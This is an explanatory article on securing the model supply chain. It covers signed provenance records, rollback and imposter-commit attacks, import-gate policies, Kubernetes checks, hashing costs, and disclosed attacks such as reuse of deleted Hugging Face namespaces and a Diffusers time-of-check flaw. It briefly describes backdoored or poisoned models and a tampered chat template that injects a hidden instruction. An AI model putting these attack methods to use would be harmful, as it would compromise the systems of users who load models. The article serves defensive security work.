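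Stolen upload tokens are a realistic threat. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens, and note that some maintainers have access to hundreds of models. A thief with such a token can replace a model's files but cannot sign the new ones if signing requires a separate credential. Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose using a publisher's hub login as the signing identity, so that uploading a model signs it automatically. This would probably lead more publishers to sign, but a thief who took over the login could both upload and sign.

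An attacker who registers a lookalike name such as "examp1e-lab", with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, can build a model in a public workflow and obtain a genuine certificate for it. A program that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept the model, so the program also needs to compare the signer's identity with the expected one. This comparison gives no protection if the expected identity was copied from the attacker's model page.

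A valid record does not rule out poisoned training data. Suppose an attacker plants harmful text on web pages that example-lab later collects for training. Example-lab trains heron-8b honestly and signs a truthful record, but the model still misbehaves. If the record lists the dataset, importers can at least find the affected models once somebody discovers the problem.

Ordinary software has a partial defence against a compromised build. Nesbitt explains that a project using in-toto can require two independent builders to produce matching output from the same source, so an attacker would have to compromise both. This rarely works for models, because training runs are hard to reproduce exactly. Even exact reproduction would not reveal poisoned data, since both builders would use the same data.

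Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers publish a short cryptographic commitment to their training data. A developer could later prove that a particular document was or was not in the committed set without revealing the rest, which might help settle a copyright dispute. The commitment does not show that the developer trained on that data and nothing else. Researchers have built ways to prove how a model was trained, but Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of none that had scaled to large models with reasonable overhead.

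If example-lab itself inserts a backdoor, the record is still valid, just as malware can carry a valid signature. But the signature makes it difficult for example-lab to deny responsibility unless it claims that someone stole its credential. The log also makes it riskier to give one customer a special version, because signing that version would add an entry that others could find.

The instructions in a signed pickle file still run when the importer loads it. The record ties those instructions to the publisher's release but doesn't limit what they can do. Converting the file to safetensors removes the instructions but changes the digests, so the publisher's signature doesn't cover the converted file. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that attackers have also targeted conversion services.

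### Old versions and other models from the same signer

Suppose version 1.0 of heron-8b includes a Python file with a security hole, which example-lab fixes in version 1.1. An attacker who controls a mirror can keep serving version 1.0 with its original record. The digests match, the signature verifies and the identity is correct, so the importer installs the vulnerable version. This is called a rollback attack, and signed commits do not prevent it either. Nesbitt describes a 2016 paper in which Torres-Arias and colleagues showed that a hostile Git server could move branch pointers to deliver vulnerable code even though every commit was signed.

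The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software updates, prevents rollback by dividing the signing among several keys. Nesbitt describes how it works:

- Offline root keys determine which other keys are valid.
- A "targets" key signs the list of files and their digests.
- A "snapshot" key signs the version number of the current list, which can only go up.
- A "timestamp" key, the only one that has to be online, signs a short-lived statement that the list is current.

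Someone who breaks into the server gets the timestamp key but cannot use it to add a file or change a digest. An updater that has received version 12 of the list will reject version 11. If the attacker keeps serving the same old list, the short-lived statements expire and the updater detects this.

A signature stored beside a model has no expiry date. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* proposes checking the signer and, where the record includes it, the model's version, but leaves freshness as an open question. An importer could also remember the timestamp of the newest version it has accepted and refuse anything older, but this does not help with a first download. Pinning an exact digest rules out rollback to an older version, but the importer has to learn about security fixes some other way.

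The same paper describes a related substitution. Example-lab may sign all its models with one identity, including a research model that its staff deliberately trained to give harmful answers. An attacker could serve that model's files, with their genuine record, under the name heron-8b. If the gate checks only for a valid signature from example-lab, it admits the wrong model.

The gate has to compare the name in the record, if there is one, with the name of the requested model, because matching by digest does not include this comparison. A build record helps, because the importer can require it to name the repository example-lab/heron-train. If example-lab trains several models from that repository, the importer also has to check the branch or another build parameter.

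### Commits that the owners never accepted

On GitHub, a publisher may not have approved a commit whose hash appears under its name. Anyone can fork a public repository, which means making a linked copy under their own account, and push a commit to the copy. GitHub stores the contents of the original and its forks together, so the new commit is also available at the original repository's address. ramimac.me's *Fork Commit Detector* calls this a fork commit, or an imposter commit if someone passes it off as part of the trusted repository.

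GitHub's web page for such a commit warns that it belongs to no branch of the repository. Chainguard's *what the fork imposter commits in github actions and ci cd* found no similar protection for people who use the command line or GitHub's API. *Cross-fork object sharing in git (is not a bug)* explains why servers do not refuse requests for these commits. To check whether a repository really contains an object, Git has to trace the history back from the tip of every branch, and a handful of such requests could overload a server.

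Attackers have used this in the case of Trivy, a security scanner. They listed the chief executive of the software company Vercel as the commit's author and made the change look like a few visual edits, according to unicrons.cloud's *sha pinning is not enough poetry edition* (2026). Git lets anyone enter any author name. The attacker only has to persuade a project to replace one pinned hash with another, while the comment beside it still gives the familiar version number. The problem affects package managers as well as GitHub's own automation. In the tj-actions and reviewdog incidents, attackers moved existing version tags to imposter commits, according to the security company StepSecurity.

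The documented attacks concern GitHub. Hugging Face instead stores each pull request inside the target repository, under a reference such as `refs/pr/5`, and developers can load a model from that reference to test it. A stranger's unmerged commit is therefore available under the publisher's name. Its hash probably also works as a pinned version, although there seems to be no public report of an attack that used this.

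A signed record protects well against a hub commit that the publisher never accepted. If somebody tricks an importer into pinning a stranger's pull request for heron-8b, the altered files will not match any record signed by example-lab. With pinning alone, the importer would download the same altered files every time.

A source commit that the publisher never accepted is harder to detect. Suppose example-lab's workflow lets employees enter the hash of the commit to build, and an employee enters one from a fork. The platform fetches the commit from the address example-lab/heron-train and accurately records that repository and hash, though nobody at example-lab reviewed the code. To catch this, the importer can download the repository's history and check that the commit is on the release branch. However, StepSecurity found that many popular GitHub Actions (reusable automation scripts) have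 legitimate releases from commits on no branch, so a strict branch requirement will also reject some honest publishers.

Blocking a bad commit by its hash doesn't reliably keep out its files. The CyberSec Guru's *GitHub’s “Verified” Commit Isn’t Unique* reports on a tool that alters a signed commit so that its hash changes while the files stay the same. An importer who wants to ban a particular model should therefore block the digests of its weights.

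### Models made from a signed model

Example-lab's signature does not cover a compressed or further-trained copy of heron-8b, because the copy's digests differ from the original's. A gate that finds "based on example-lab/heron-8b" on the copy's page and checks only the original's signature could admit the copy without verifying it. The uploader wrote that description and could have converted a different model or altered heron-8b during conversion.

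An importer can check a conversion by repeating it on the signed original and comparing the results, if the converter has published the exact tool and settings. Otherwise the importer has to decide whether to trust the converter. A signed record from the converter would at least show who made the conversion.

### Whether a secure hub makes signing redundant

Nesbitt describes having much the same conversation four or five times in a month with people who doubt that signing is worthwhile. They already download over an encrypted connection, the registry (the software equivalent of a model hub) already publishes hashes, and their projects already pin those hashes. Nesbitt concedes that a signature adds little visible benefit when nothing has gone wrong. It becomes useful when someone has broken into a server or replaced a file on a mirror.

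Kalu and Davis also concede that signing can be redundant when a registry authenticates its publishers, controls access and keeps audit logs, and a user downloads straight from it over a secure connection. They argue that these protections do not extend beyond the registry. A company's cache may hold an outdated or altered copy, and a mirror may have weaker security. A volunteer may re-host the files elsewhere, or an employee may carry them on a disk into a network with no internet connection. Someone who gets the files in one of these ways cannot rely on the registry's login rules and audit logs, but can still check a signature.

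Meiklejohn and colleagues describe verification as entirely offline, while *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* recommends traditional keys for isolated networks because checking keyless signatures requires access to Sigstore's public services. Both can be right, because the bundle already contains the certificate and the log proof, but the checking program also needs up-to-date keys for Fulcio and the log, which it normally fetches online. Operators of an isolated network would have to bring in those keys as well.

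Kalu and Davis also doubt that registries are as secure as the argument assumes. In 2013, intruders broke into RubyGems.org, the registry for the Ruby programming language, through a flaw in its web software, and its staff had to rebuild the service and verify the packages. In 2016, a bug there allowed attackers to replace certain uploaded files. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests that model hubs are vulnerable too.

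An importer can check files from a mirror without a signature by getting the digest from the hub over a secure connection and comparing it with the digest of the downloaded files. Kalu and Davis may disagree with this less than it seems, because their definition of signing includes plain digests that the publisher distributes through an authenticated channel it controls, such as its own website. The remaining disagreement is over who vouches for the digest. If the hub does, an attacker only has to break into the hub before the first download, whereas if the publisher does, the attacker has to compromise the publisher too.

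The paper is a position paper and does not measure how often attackers tamper with mirrors or caches, so it is hard to say how much risk signing removes for a company that downloads directly from a large hub. The benefit is clearer for companies that get models through several intermediaries.

### Which registry delivered the file

A signature cannot show which registry delivered a file, and *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* explains how attackers exploit this gap in ordinary software. Suppose a company, Acme, keeps a package called `@acme/utils` on a private registry, and an attacker manages to publish a package with the same name and a higher version number on a public one. An installer that searches both registries may choose the attacker's package. This is called dependency confusion, and in 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated it against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than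 30 other organisations. The usual defence is a setting that specifies which registry to use for each name. If the setting is wrong, the user gets no warning, and the installed package holds no evidence of where it came from.

The paper proposes giving every registry its own signing key. The publisher signs a package, then the registry checks it and adds its own signature. Users list which registry may supply which package names and pin the fingerprint of that registry's key, so their software rejects packages from anywhere else. The paper reports that none of eight existing package systems combines all of these features. NuGet, Microsoft's package system, came closest, but its registry signatures are optional and its installation program does not check them by default.

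The paper also gives a proof that the probability of a successful attack is zero. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that attackers never obtain the registry's key, and the paper includes the caveat that some small probability remains if keys can leak.

A registry signature seems to add only a modest benefit for models that their publishers have signed. If Acme's import gate requires Acme's own signer identity for every model under Acme's name, the gate rejects an attacker's substitute from any registry. A registry signature would help more with models that have no publisher signature. It would also let Acme distinguish a copy that had passed its internal security scan from identical files that an employee downloaded directly, but the gate could do the same by signing its own record for each model it admits.

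## Requiring a record for every imported model: the checks and their cost

The standard signing program can check a model's signature, but users must make sure the check happens before a model runs, as Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* acknowledges. An import gate does this automatically by downloading each requested model into an isolated storage area, checking it there and releasing it only if it passes.

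### The import procedure

Suppose an employee of Acme asks for a model by name. The gate works through these steps:

1. Look up the name in Acme's policy, which gives the expected signer identity, login service, source repository and branch.
2. Ask the hub for the model's current commit hash and write it down.
3. Download the files by that hash, not by name, without loading or running any of them.
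4. Hash every file as it arrives, with the same method that the signer used.
5. Check the record's signature, certificate and log proof, and check that the log's timestamp falls within the certificate's validity period.
6. Compare the signer, login service, repository, branch and model name with the policy. Check that the source commit is on the expected branch, or that it is the exact commit in the policy if the policy names one.
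7. Compare the downloaded files with the record. Reject the model if a digest differs, if a listed file is missing or if there is a file that the record does not list.
8. Copy the model to internal storage under a single digest computed from its manifest, and keep the record, the hub commit and the date with it.

Step 7 rejects extra files because an attacker could leave every signed file intact and add a Python file that runs when the model loads. IBM likewise tells users to check that they have not added, removed or modified any files before they verify a Granite model. The rule also rejects harmless files that the signer left out, such as a README, and hub repositories often contain these. The policy can list a few of them for the gate to delete.

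The gate can reject many bad models before it downloads any weights. A record is usually a few kilobytes, and the hub's pointer files give the digest of each weight file. The gate can therefore do steps 5 and 6 and compare the pointers with the record in a second or two. It still has to hash the weights after downloading them.

After step 8, Acme's systems request the model by its digest and no longer depend on the hub. The stored copies also form an inventory. Chaudhuri and colleagues advise organisations to keep an accurate one so they can find every affected model when somebody discovers a problem.

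### Two imports of heron-8b

Acme imports heron-8b from example-lab, and it passes the checks. A month later, an attacker steals an example-lab employee's upload token and replaces the model's chat template with one that adds a hidden instruction to every conversation. Acme then requests the model again.

| Check | First import | Second import |
|---|---|---|
| Hub commit | a83f5c20 | e7720b1d |
| Signature | Valid | Valid |
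| Signer | Release workflow in example-lab/heron-train, as expected | The same |
| Log | Timestamp 14:03, certificate valid from 14:02 to 14:12 | The same |
| Repository and branch | example-lab/heron-train, "release", as expected | The same |
| Source commit | 4be09d71, on the release branch | The same |
| Files | All seven match | Six match, but `chat_template.jinja` has digest 91be5d07 instead of 3d916fa0 |
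| Result | Admitted and stored as c6f2185d | Rejected |

The thief left example-lab's record in place, so every check on the record itself passes again. A gate that stopped after verifying the signature would have admitted the model. Comparing the files reveals the change, and the gate logs the name of the altered file, which Acme can pass on to example-lab. Acme's servers keep running c6f2185d in the meantime.

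If the thief instead signed a new record with their own account, it would fail at step 6, because the signer is wrong. An extra Python file would fail at step 7. If the thief deleted the record, the result would depend on the policy.

### A sample policy

Acme writes its own policy, since no outside body decides which signers it should trust. The Coalition for Secure AI considers this an advantage because users can react quickly to a compromise. If example-lab announces that someone has taken over its release workflow, Acme can delete example-lab's entry from the policy the same day, without waiting for anyone to revoke a key.

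In plain words, Acme's policy might read:

1. Our systems load outside models only from internal storage, and only by digest.
2. The security team keeps a list of publishers that sign their models. For each one it records the signer identity, login service, source repository and branch, and confirms them through a channel other than the model's page on the hub.
3. The gate admits a model from a listed publisher if its record passes every check and none of its files can run code on loading.
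4. The gate blocks any model whose record fails a check. It also blocks a model with no record if the publisher is on the list.
5. The gate quarantines models from publishers that do not sign, until a reviewer decides.
6. An exception covers one digest, one purpose and at most 90 days. It has a named owner and a written reason, and somebody other than the owner approves it. Nobody may grant an exception for a model whose record failed.
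7. If the gate breaks down during an outage, the engineer on call may bypass it after entering a reason. The security team gets an alert immediately and reviews the bypass the next working day.
8. Every night, a program compares the models in use with the current policy and reports any that no longer comply.

Rule 4 matters most against a thief who can't forge a record. If a missing record always led to quarantine, the thief could delete example-lab's record and hope that a hurried reviewer would approve the model. Acme therefore has to remember which publishers sign their records. This doesn't help the first time Acme deals with a publisher, because it doesn't yet know whether that publisher signs.

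Rule 6 ties each exception to a digest because an exception for a name would also cover anything the publisher, or an attacker, later uploads under that name.

### Google's precedent

Google has enforced similar rules on its own software for years. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a check called BAB that applies to every service on Borg, the system that runs Google's programs across its data centres. The team behind each service writes a policy for it, and BAB checks each submitted job against that policy before Borg gives the job the cryptographic credentials it needs to identify itself to other services. By default, the code must come from a specified place in Google's source repository, which generally means that a second engineer has reviewed it. The build system must also produce a signed record that traces the program back to its source.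 BAB can refuse a job even from an employee who has permission to start it.

Google's system also has counterparts to rules 6 to 8. Services that handle no sensitive data can have looser policies, and in rare cases other services can get an approved exception. In an emergency, a developer can override the check with a written justification. BAB then logs the job, with a reference to a snapshot of its code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. At least once a day, another process looks for running jobs that no longer meet their policy.

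Google sells a similar check to its cloud customers. The check has a "dry run" mode that logs violations without blocking anything, and Google Cloud's *Key concepts* recommends this mode mainly for testing a policy before it takes effect. According to Google Cloud, Google's own engineers started with dry runs and found existing problems that way, but the operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them, and new projects at Google now typically start with enforcement. A company with hundreds of models already in use probably has to start with a dry run, but Google's experience suggests setting an end date for it.

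BAB is a weaker precedent for models from outside. Google designed it to stop its own employees, or someone using their accounts, from making changes to software alone, and Google controls that software from development to deployment. Google acknowledges that it often lacks the same review controls for outside developers' changes to open-source code. Its use of signed records was also less advanced for models than for other software. In April 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that Google was still adopting signed SLSA records for its models, and that the higher SLSA levels were especially hard to reach because training is long, expensive and difficult to isolate. They recommend treating the publishers of open models from other organisations as untrusted.

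### Models without a record

A gate that rejected every unsigned model would be simple to build, but it would reject models that many companies need. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a "promotion gate" with three outcomes: allow, quarantine or block. They assume that many models will arrive without trustworthy records, so the gate also considers other evidence.

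They divide the claims about a model into two groups. Training claims cover how it was made, including the datasets, code commit, software environment and training settings. Release claims cover how to use it safely, such as its file format, whether it contains code, security scan results and the permissions it needs. The gate checks whatever signed evidence exists for these claims, scans the files and writes a machine-readable report of its decision. Admitted models still run with few permissions and restricted network access, in case the gate missed something.

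In one worked example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads weights and a tokenizer that have no signer identity, in a format that can run code during loading. The gate refuses to load the files and extracts any embedded scripts for inspection. It then quarantines the model and reports possible fixes, such as repackaging the weights in a safe format or getting a signature. If the organisation has a sandbox (an isolated environment for running suspicious programs), it can load the model there and watch for unexpected network connections or new processes. Signs of an attack would change the decision from quarantine to block.

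Tan and colleagues have published a design but no results. They plan to test it on a copy of an earlier attack on the PyTorch library's dependencies, on malicious files that other researchers collected from Hugging Face, and on models with backdoors. They would count the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's policies. A gate that quarantined every unsigned model could score well on that measure while being useless in practice. They also plan to measure how often the gate stops harmless models, how many exceptions people request, and how often a quarantine report includes the reviewer's next step. These numbers will probably be more informative, and they would show how much staff time a gate takes, which the published speed tests do not measure.

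In Acme's quarantine, a reviewer might first compare the digests of the weights with those in signed records Acme already has. If an unknown account has re-uploaded heron-8b's weights unchanged, the digests match and example-lab's record still applies. If no digests match, the reviewer scans the files, inspects any code and the chat template, and converts pickle files to safetensors in a sandbox. Scanning does not detect backdoors in the weights, as Tan and colleagues concede, so the reviewer also has to consider what harm the model could do in its intended use. A model that sorts internal documents without network access can do less damage than one that writes code.

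If the reviewer approves the model, Acme can sign its own record for it. The record might state that a named reviewer scanned the files with the listed digests on 3 December, found no executable code and approved them until March for sorting documents. Servers can then require Acme's signature on every model, including those that arrived with a publisher's record, and check for only one signer.

Someone might later see "signed" and conclude that the model came from the publisher named on its page, but Acme's signature is not evidence of that. It would be sensible to give reviews their own signer identity and `predicateType` so that no program can confuse them with origin records.

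### Comparing weights with a known model

A reviewer can sometimes check a model's ancestry from its weights. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free tool released in 2026, estimates whether two language models share a common origin. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, the kit first compares the models' configurations. If that comparison is inconclusive, it takes five measurements from the weights and combines them into a score between 0 and 1.

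The simplest measurement is the cosine, which shows how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For the weights (3, 4) and (3, 5), the cosine is (3×3 + 4×5) divided by the lengths of the two lists, 5 and about 5.83, which gives 0.99. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. Further training usually changes weights only a little, so a model and its descendant score high, while two models trained separately score close to zero even if they have the same structure. The other measurements compare the vectors that represent words, the small normalisation layers, and how the size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last.

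The kit leaves tokenizers out of the score because independently trained models, such as StableLM and Pythia, can use the same tokenizer and would otherwise look related.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, counting a score of 0.70 or more as a match. The kit classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly. The reported precision of 98.1% and recall of 94.6% imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. It recognised every ordinary further-trained or compressed copy. The errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers. The kit can also search for a model's likely ancestor in a database of about 150 base models from 20 publishers.

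The kit could help with the volunteer's compressed copy of heron-8b, which example-lab's record does not cover. A high score would support the claim that the copy descends from heron-8b. But a version that an attacker had backdoored through a little extra training would also score high, because the kit is designed to recognize related models despite such changes. Help Net Security also mentions no test pairs built to deceive the kit. In the first stage, the kit reportedly counts pairs with identical configurations as related. Anyone can copy a configuration file, so a reviewer should insist on seeing the weight measurements.

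### Where to check in Kubernetes

Many companies run models on Kubernetes, which distributes programs across a group of machines. The programs run in pods, each made up of one or more containers (programs packaged with the files they need). Programs called admission controllers can examine a request for a new pod and refuse it. Companies already use these controllers to check signatures on container images, so they seem the obvious place to check models too.

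An admission controller receives the request but often not the model. As Georgii Kliukovkin, a contributor to the model-serving platform KServe, explains in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a typical request contains only a link to a storage bucket or a hub. After Kubernetes approves the pod, a helper program called the storage initializer downloads whatever the link points to. A controller could look up the link's current commit and check that, but the link might point to something else by the time the download starts.

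Kliukovkin's placement rule is to check at admission if the request contains a reference that fixes the bytes, and otherwise to check in the program that downloads them. A company can package a model as a container image, which has a digest, but this is not always enough:

| How the model arrives | What downloads it | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| As an image in a helper container ("modelcar") | The container runtime | At admission |
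| As an image that the pod mounts as a read-only volume | Kubernetes itself | At admission |
| As an image that the storage initializer unpacks | The storage initializer | During the download |
| As loose files from a bucket or hub | The storage initializer | During the download |

In the first two cases, the request must identify the image by digest, not by tag. In the second, current signature checkers also need custom settings to find the reference to the mounted image. In the third, the image has a digest, but the request passes it to the storage initializer as ordinary text, which existing signature checkers do not inspect.

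For loose files, Kliukovkin has proposed adding digest and signature checks to KServe's storage initializer. In July 2026, KServe had merged his code for mounting images as volumes, but its community was still reviewing the verification proposal and the code for the third case. KServe does not seem to have announced merging either since then. For now, a company that uses KServe with loose files has to add its own check.

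### Failing closed

A check can fail without showing that the model is bad. The signature file may be missing, or the checking program may crash or be unable to get the keys. A gate "fails closed" if it refuses the model in these cases and "fails open" if it lets the model through. The enforce mode in Kliukovkin's proposal fails closed, for the same reason that Acme blocks a listed publisher's model if its record is missing. This lets an attacker who controls the storage stop new pods from starting by damaging the files. Kliukovkin accepts this, and for most companies an outage is probably better than running an attacker's model.

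The proposal also has a warn mode, which reports a failed check but still starts the pod. Kliukovkin describes it as a temporary aid for moving existing systems to enforcement and says it provides no security guarantee. Administrators could set the mode separately for each namespace (a division of the cluster, often one per team), but teams could not set it, since a careless team might turn enforcement off.

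Companies can already use the model validation operator, a Sigstore project. An administrator installs it in a Kubernetes cluster and specifies where the model and its signature are stored, and which signer identity and login service to expect. Developers then label each pod that uses the model. When Kubernetes creates a labeled pod, the operator inserts a small container that checks the signature, and the pod's main program starts only if the check succeeds.

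Sigstore announced the operator as an alpha version. It could check only models on mounted volumes and supported one set of verification settings per namespace, which is awkward for a team with models from several publishers. The operator does not check pods without the label, so a company also needs an admission rule that refuses unlabelled pods that serve models. Kliukovkin adds that the operator does not detect KServe's downloads and cannot pin a model to a digest. The operator seems a reasonable choice for models that an import gate has already placed on a volume, with Acme's gate as the expected signer.

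### What the checks cost

Hashing takes almost all the computing time. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed their signing program on large open models, averaging five runs on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory. The program split files into 1 GB chunks and hashed them in parallel. The last column below is model size divided by hashing time.

| Model | Size (GB) | Hashing (s) | Hashing and signing (s) | Hashing speed (GB/s) |
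|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 14.0 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9 | 1.05 | 1.48 | 29 |
| Gemma 7B | 47.7 | 1.73 | 2.23 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 262.9 | 167.36 | 168.26 | 1.6 |
| Falcon 180B | 334.4 | 266.03 | 266.81 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276.0 | 1,940.62 | 1,941.23 | 1.2 |

Signing added about half a second for most models and less than a second for all, mainly because of the call to Sigstore's log. Checking a signature added about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time, because it needed no network connection. An importer's checking time is therefore close to the time in the hashing column.

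The speed drops sharply between Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 70B because the larger models do not fit in the machine's memory. Linux keeps recently used files in memory, so the program could read the small models from there but had to read most of the large ones from disk. An importer may get the fast speed when hashing a model right after downloading it, but probably not when checking an old copy on disk. At 1.2 GB per second, hashing heron-8b's 16 GB would take about 13 seconds. The 405B model took 32 minutes, which is a long time if a company repeats the check whenever a server starts.

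Hashing the file during the download avoids this second reading. Kliukovkin compared the two approaches on a rented server with 8 virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and a fairly slow disk (about 130 MB per second), and reported median times. The files came from storage on the same machine so that variations in internet speed would not affect the results.

| Method | 14 GB model (s) | 140 GB model (s) |
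|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 | 2,220.4 |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 | 2,219.8 |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 (+53.4%) |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, because one processor core could hash data much faster than the disk and network supplied it. Hashing the 140 GB model afterwards added 20 minutes, or 53%, because the server had to read the file from disk again. A faster disk would shorten this, so the 53% is specific to that server.

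Hashing a file during a download is a little harder because SHA-256 reads the file from start to end, whereas many download programs fetch several parts at once. The signing program's chunks help because a gate can hash each chunk separately as it arrives, provided that the record uses the same chunks. Kliukovkin did not time the signature check, but Meiklejohn and colleagues measured 6 milliseconds, which suggests that the check takes little time if the gate already has Sigstore's keys.

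Kliukovkin also measured how long a new server takes to give its first answer with each way of delivering a model. With 140 GB of loose files, this took about 40 minutes every time, because KServe downloads them again for each pod. With the model mounted as an image, the first start on a machine took 76 minutes, because the software writes the image to disk and then unpacks it, but later starts on the same machine took 11.7 seconds. The test used a tiny working model padded with random data, so these times leave out loading a real language model onto a GPU. Packaging models as images also lets companies check signatures at admission. In one test run with large loose files, Kubernetes kept stopping the storage initializer for using too much memory until Kliukovkin raised its limit fourfold.

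*Sentry*, the 2025 paper by Andrew Gan and Zahra Ghodsi, moves the hashing to the GPU, the processor that runs the model. Some servers copy weights straight from storage to the GPU, which a check on the main processor would prevent. Sentry hashes the weights once they are in the GPU's memory, so it also covers changes made to the files after an earlier check. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of them at the same time and combines the results in pairs until one digest remains, much as a transparency log does with its entries. For heron-8b this would take about two million blocks and 21 rounds of pairing.

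Software usually scatters a model's layers across the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi first tried copying them into one continuous block, which doubled the memory the model needed. Their faster version leaves the layers in place and uses a table of their addresses, which took only 54 MB of extra memory for an 8.6 GB model. Sentry can also produce a digest for each layer, so if a developer trains only the last few layers of a signed model, a user could confirm that the others have not changed.

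The fastest version of Sentry was between 11 and 269 times as fast as Sigstore's hashing on an ordinary processor. The highest figure is for SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, which most records use and modern processors have special instructions for, Sentry was at most 30 times as fast on the main test GPU and 52 times as fast on another. The comparison also favours Sentry because the ordinary processor hashed each model in a single sequence, taking up to 26 seconds for the 8.6 GB model. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed 14 GB in less than a second by hashing chunks in parallel on a larger machine.

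Sentry's largest test model had only 1.6 billion weights, and it runs only on Nvidia GPUs. Sentry does not cover the configuration, the chat template or any Python code, because these never reach the GPU's memory. Its digests differ from the file digests in an ordinary origin record, so Acme would have to compute a Sentry digest when the gate admits a model, sign it, and have the servers check it each time they load the weights.

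## What attack experiments show about names, commit hashes and signatures

The checks take little computing time, so the case for an import gate depends mainly on which attacks it would stop. Three groups of researchers published relevant demonstrations between September 2025 and August 2026. One group took over the names of publishers that had deleted their accounts. Another found that a popular library could check one version of a model and then run code from a newer one. The third changed the answers users saw without changing the model's weights.

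### Taking over a deleted publisher's name

Author names on Hugging Face are unique but not permanent. When a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker could use such a name.

Suppose example-lab deletes its Hugging Face account. Programs that request example-lab/heron-8b now get a "not found" error, and their owners will probably notice. If an attacker registers the name example-lab and uploads a different model called heron-8b, the programs start working again, but they load the attacker's model.

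A transfer is harder to notice. Suppose a company buys example-lab and moves heron-8b to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so users have little reason to update their code. The redirect continues even if the company later deletes the example-lab account. But if an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model called heron-8b, that model takes precedence over the redirect, and users get it without seeing an error.

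Saraf and Balassiano tested the deletion case on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for running models. Customers can deploy Hugging Face models from its catalogue, where a green check mark shows that Google has verified that a model can be deployed. The researchers found several models that still had the mark although their authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the old account names and uploaded a model containing code that would give them remote control of the machine running it. When Vertex AI deployed the model under the old name, they got access to that machine, but Google had confined them to a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud.

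The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent. The researchers gained the permissions of the Azure endpoint running the model, which would give an attacker a foothold in a customer's systems. They removed the harmful code after each test.

They also found thousands of GitHub projects that referred to models whose author names anyone could register. Some of these projects were popular, and the names sometimes appeared in default settings that a user might never look at. Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, also offered several such models, so a company could receive a replaced model without using Hugging Face directly.

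Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose author accounts no longer exist and stops customers from deploying them. This should catch most abandoned names, but an attacker might register a deleted name before the next scan, which would then find an existing account. Google could prevent this by storing the commit hash of each model it verifies and deploying only that commit.

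A pinned commit protects users in the same way. Suppose Acme requests heron-8b at hub commit a83f5c20 after an attacker has taken over the name. There are two likely outcomes:

- The attacker's repository does not contain that commit, so the download fails.
- The attacker has copied example-lab's original history into the new repository, so Acme gets the original files.

Acme may suffer an outage, but it will not run the attacker's model, because the attacker has no practical way to forge other files with the same hash. However, if an engineer deletes the hash from the code to end the outage, the program will download the latest version and could run the attacker's model. A project that pins for the first time after the takeover pins the attacker's commit.

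A signed record helps in both situations, as long as the attacker cannot get the old signer identity along with the old name. Example-lab signs with a workflow on another platform, so taking over its Hugging Face name would not be enough to forge its signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose using the hub login as the signing identity, which would be riskier here. Whoever registered the name example-lab might also be able to sign as example-lab, unless the certificate included an account number that the hub never reuses.

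Name reuse also affects the small web applications that people host on Hugging Face. An application's web address joins the author's name and the application's name with a hyphen, so "example-lab" with "demo" and "example" with "lab-demo" produce the same address. An attacker may therefore not need the deleted author's exact name. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) counted 5,069 deleted applications in 30 days in spring 2025 and found nine websites that still embedded a deleted application that an attacker could replace. It describes its findings as a lower bound.

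### Changing a repository between two requests

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for running models that generate images, video and audio. According to The Hacker News, it had more than 8.1 million downloads in July 2026. Like the Transformers library, it is supposed to refuse to run Python code from a model's repository unless the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) of the security company Zafran described several ways around this protection.

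One of the flaws came from the order in which Diffusers loaded a model:

1. It requested the configuration file from the latest version of the repository.
2. It stopped if the configuration called for custom code that the user had not allowed.
3. It requested the rest of the repository, again in the latest version.
4. It read the configuration a second time, from the downloaded copy, and ran any custom code that it called for.

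Diffusers fetched the configuration with one function and the whole repository with another, so it looked up the latest version twice. If somebody uploaded a new version between the two lookups, the library checked a harmless configuration and then ran code from the new version. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

The gap between the two requests was about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, gives about half a second. In the demonstration it describes, the tester paused the program between the requests and uploaded the new version by hand. This proves that the flaw existed, but not that an attacker could upload a new version in so short a time.

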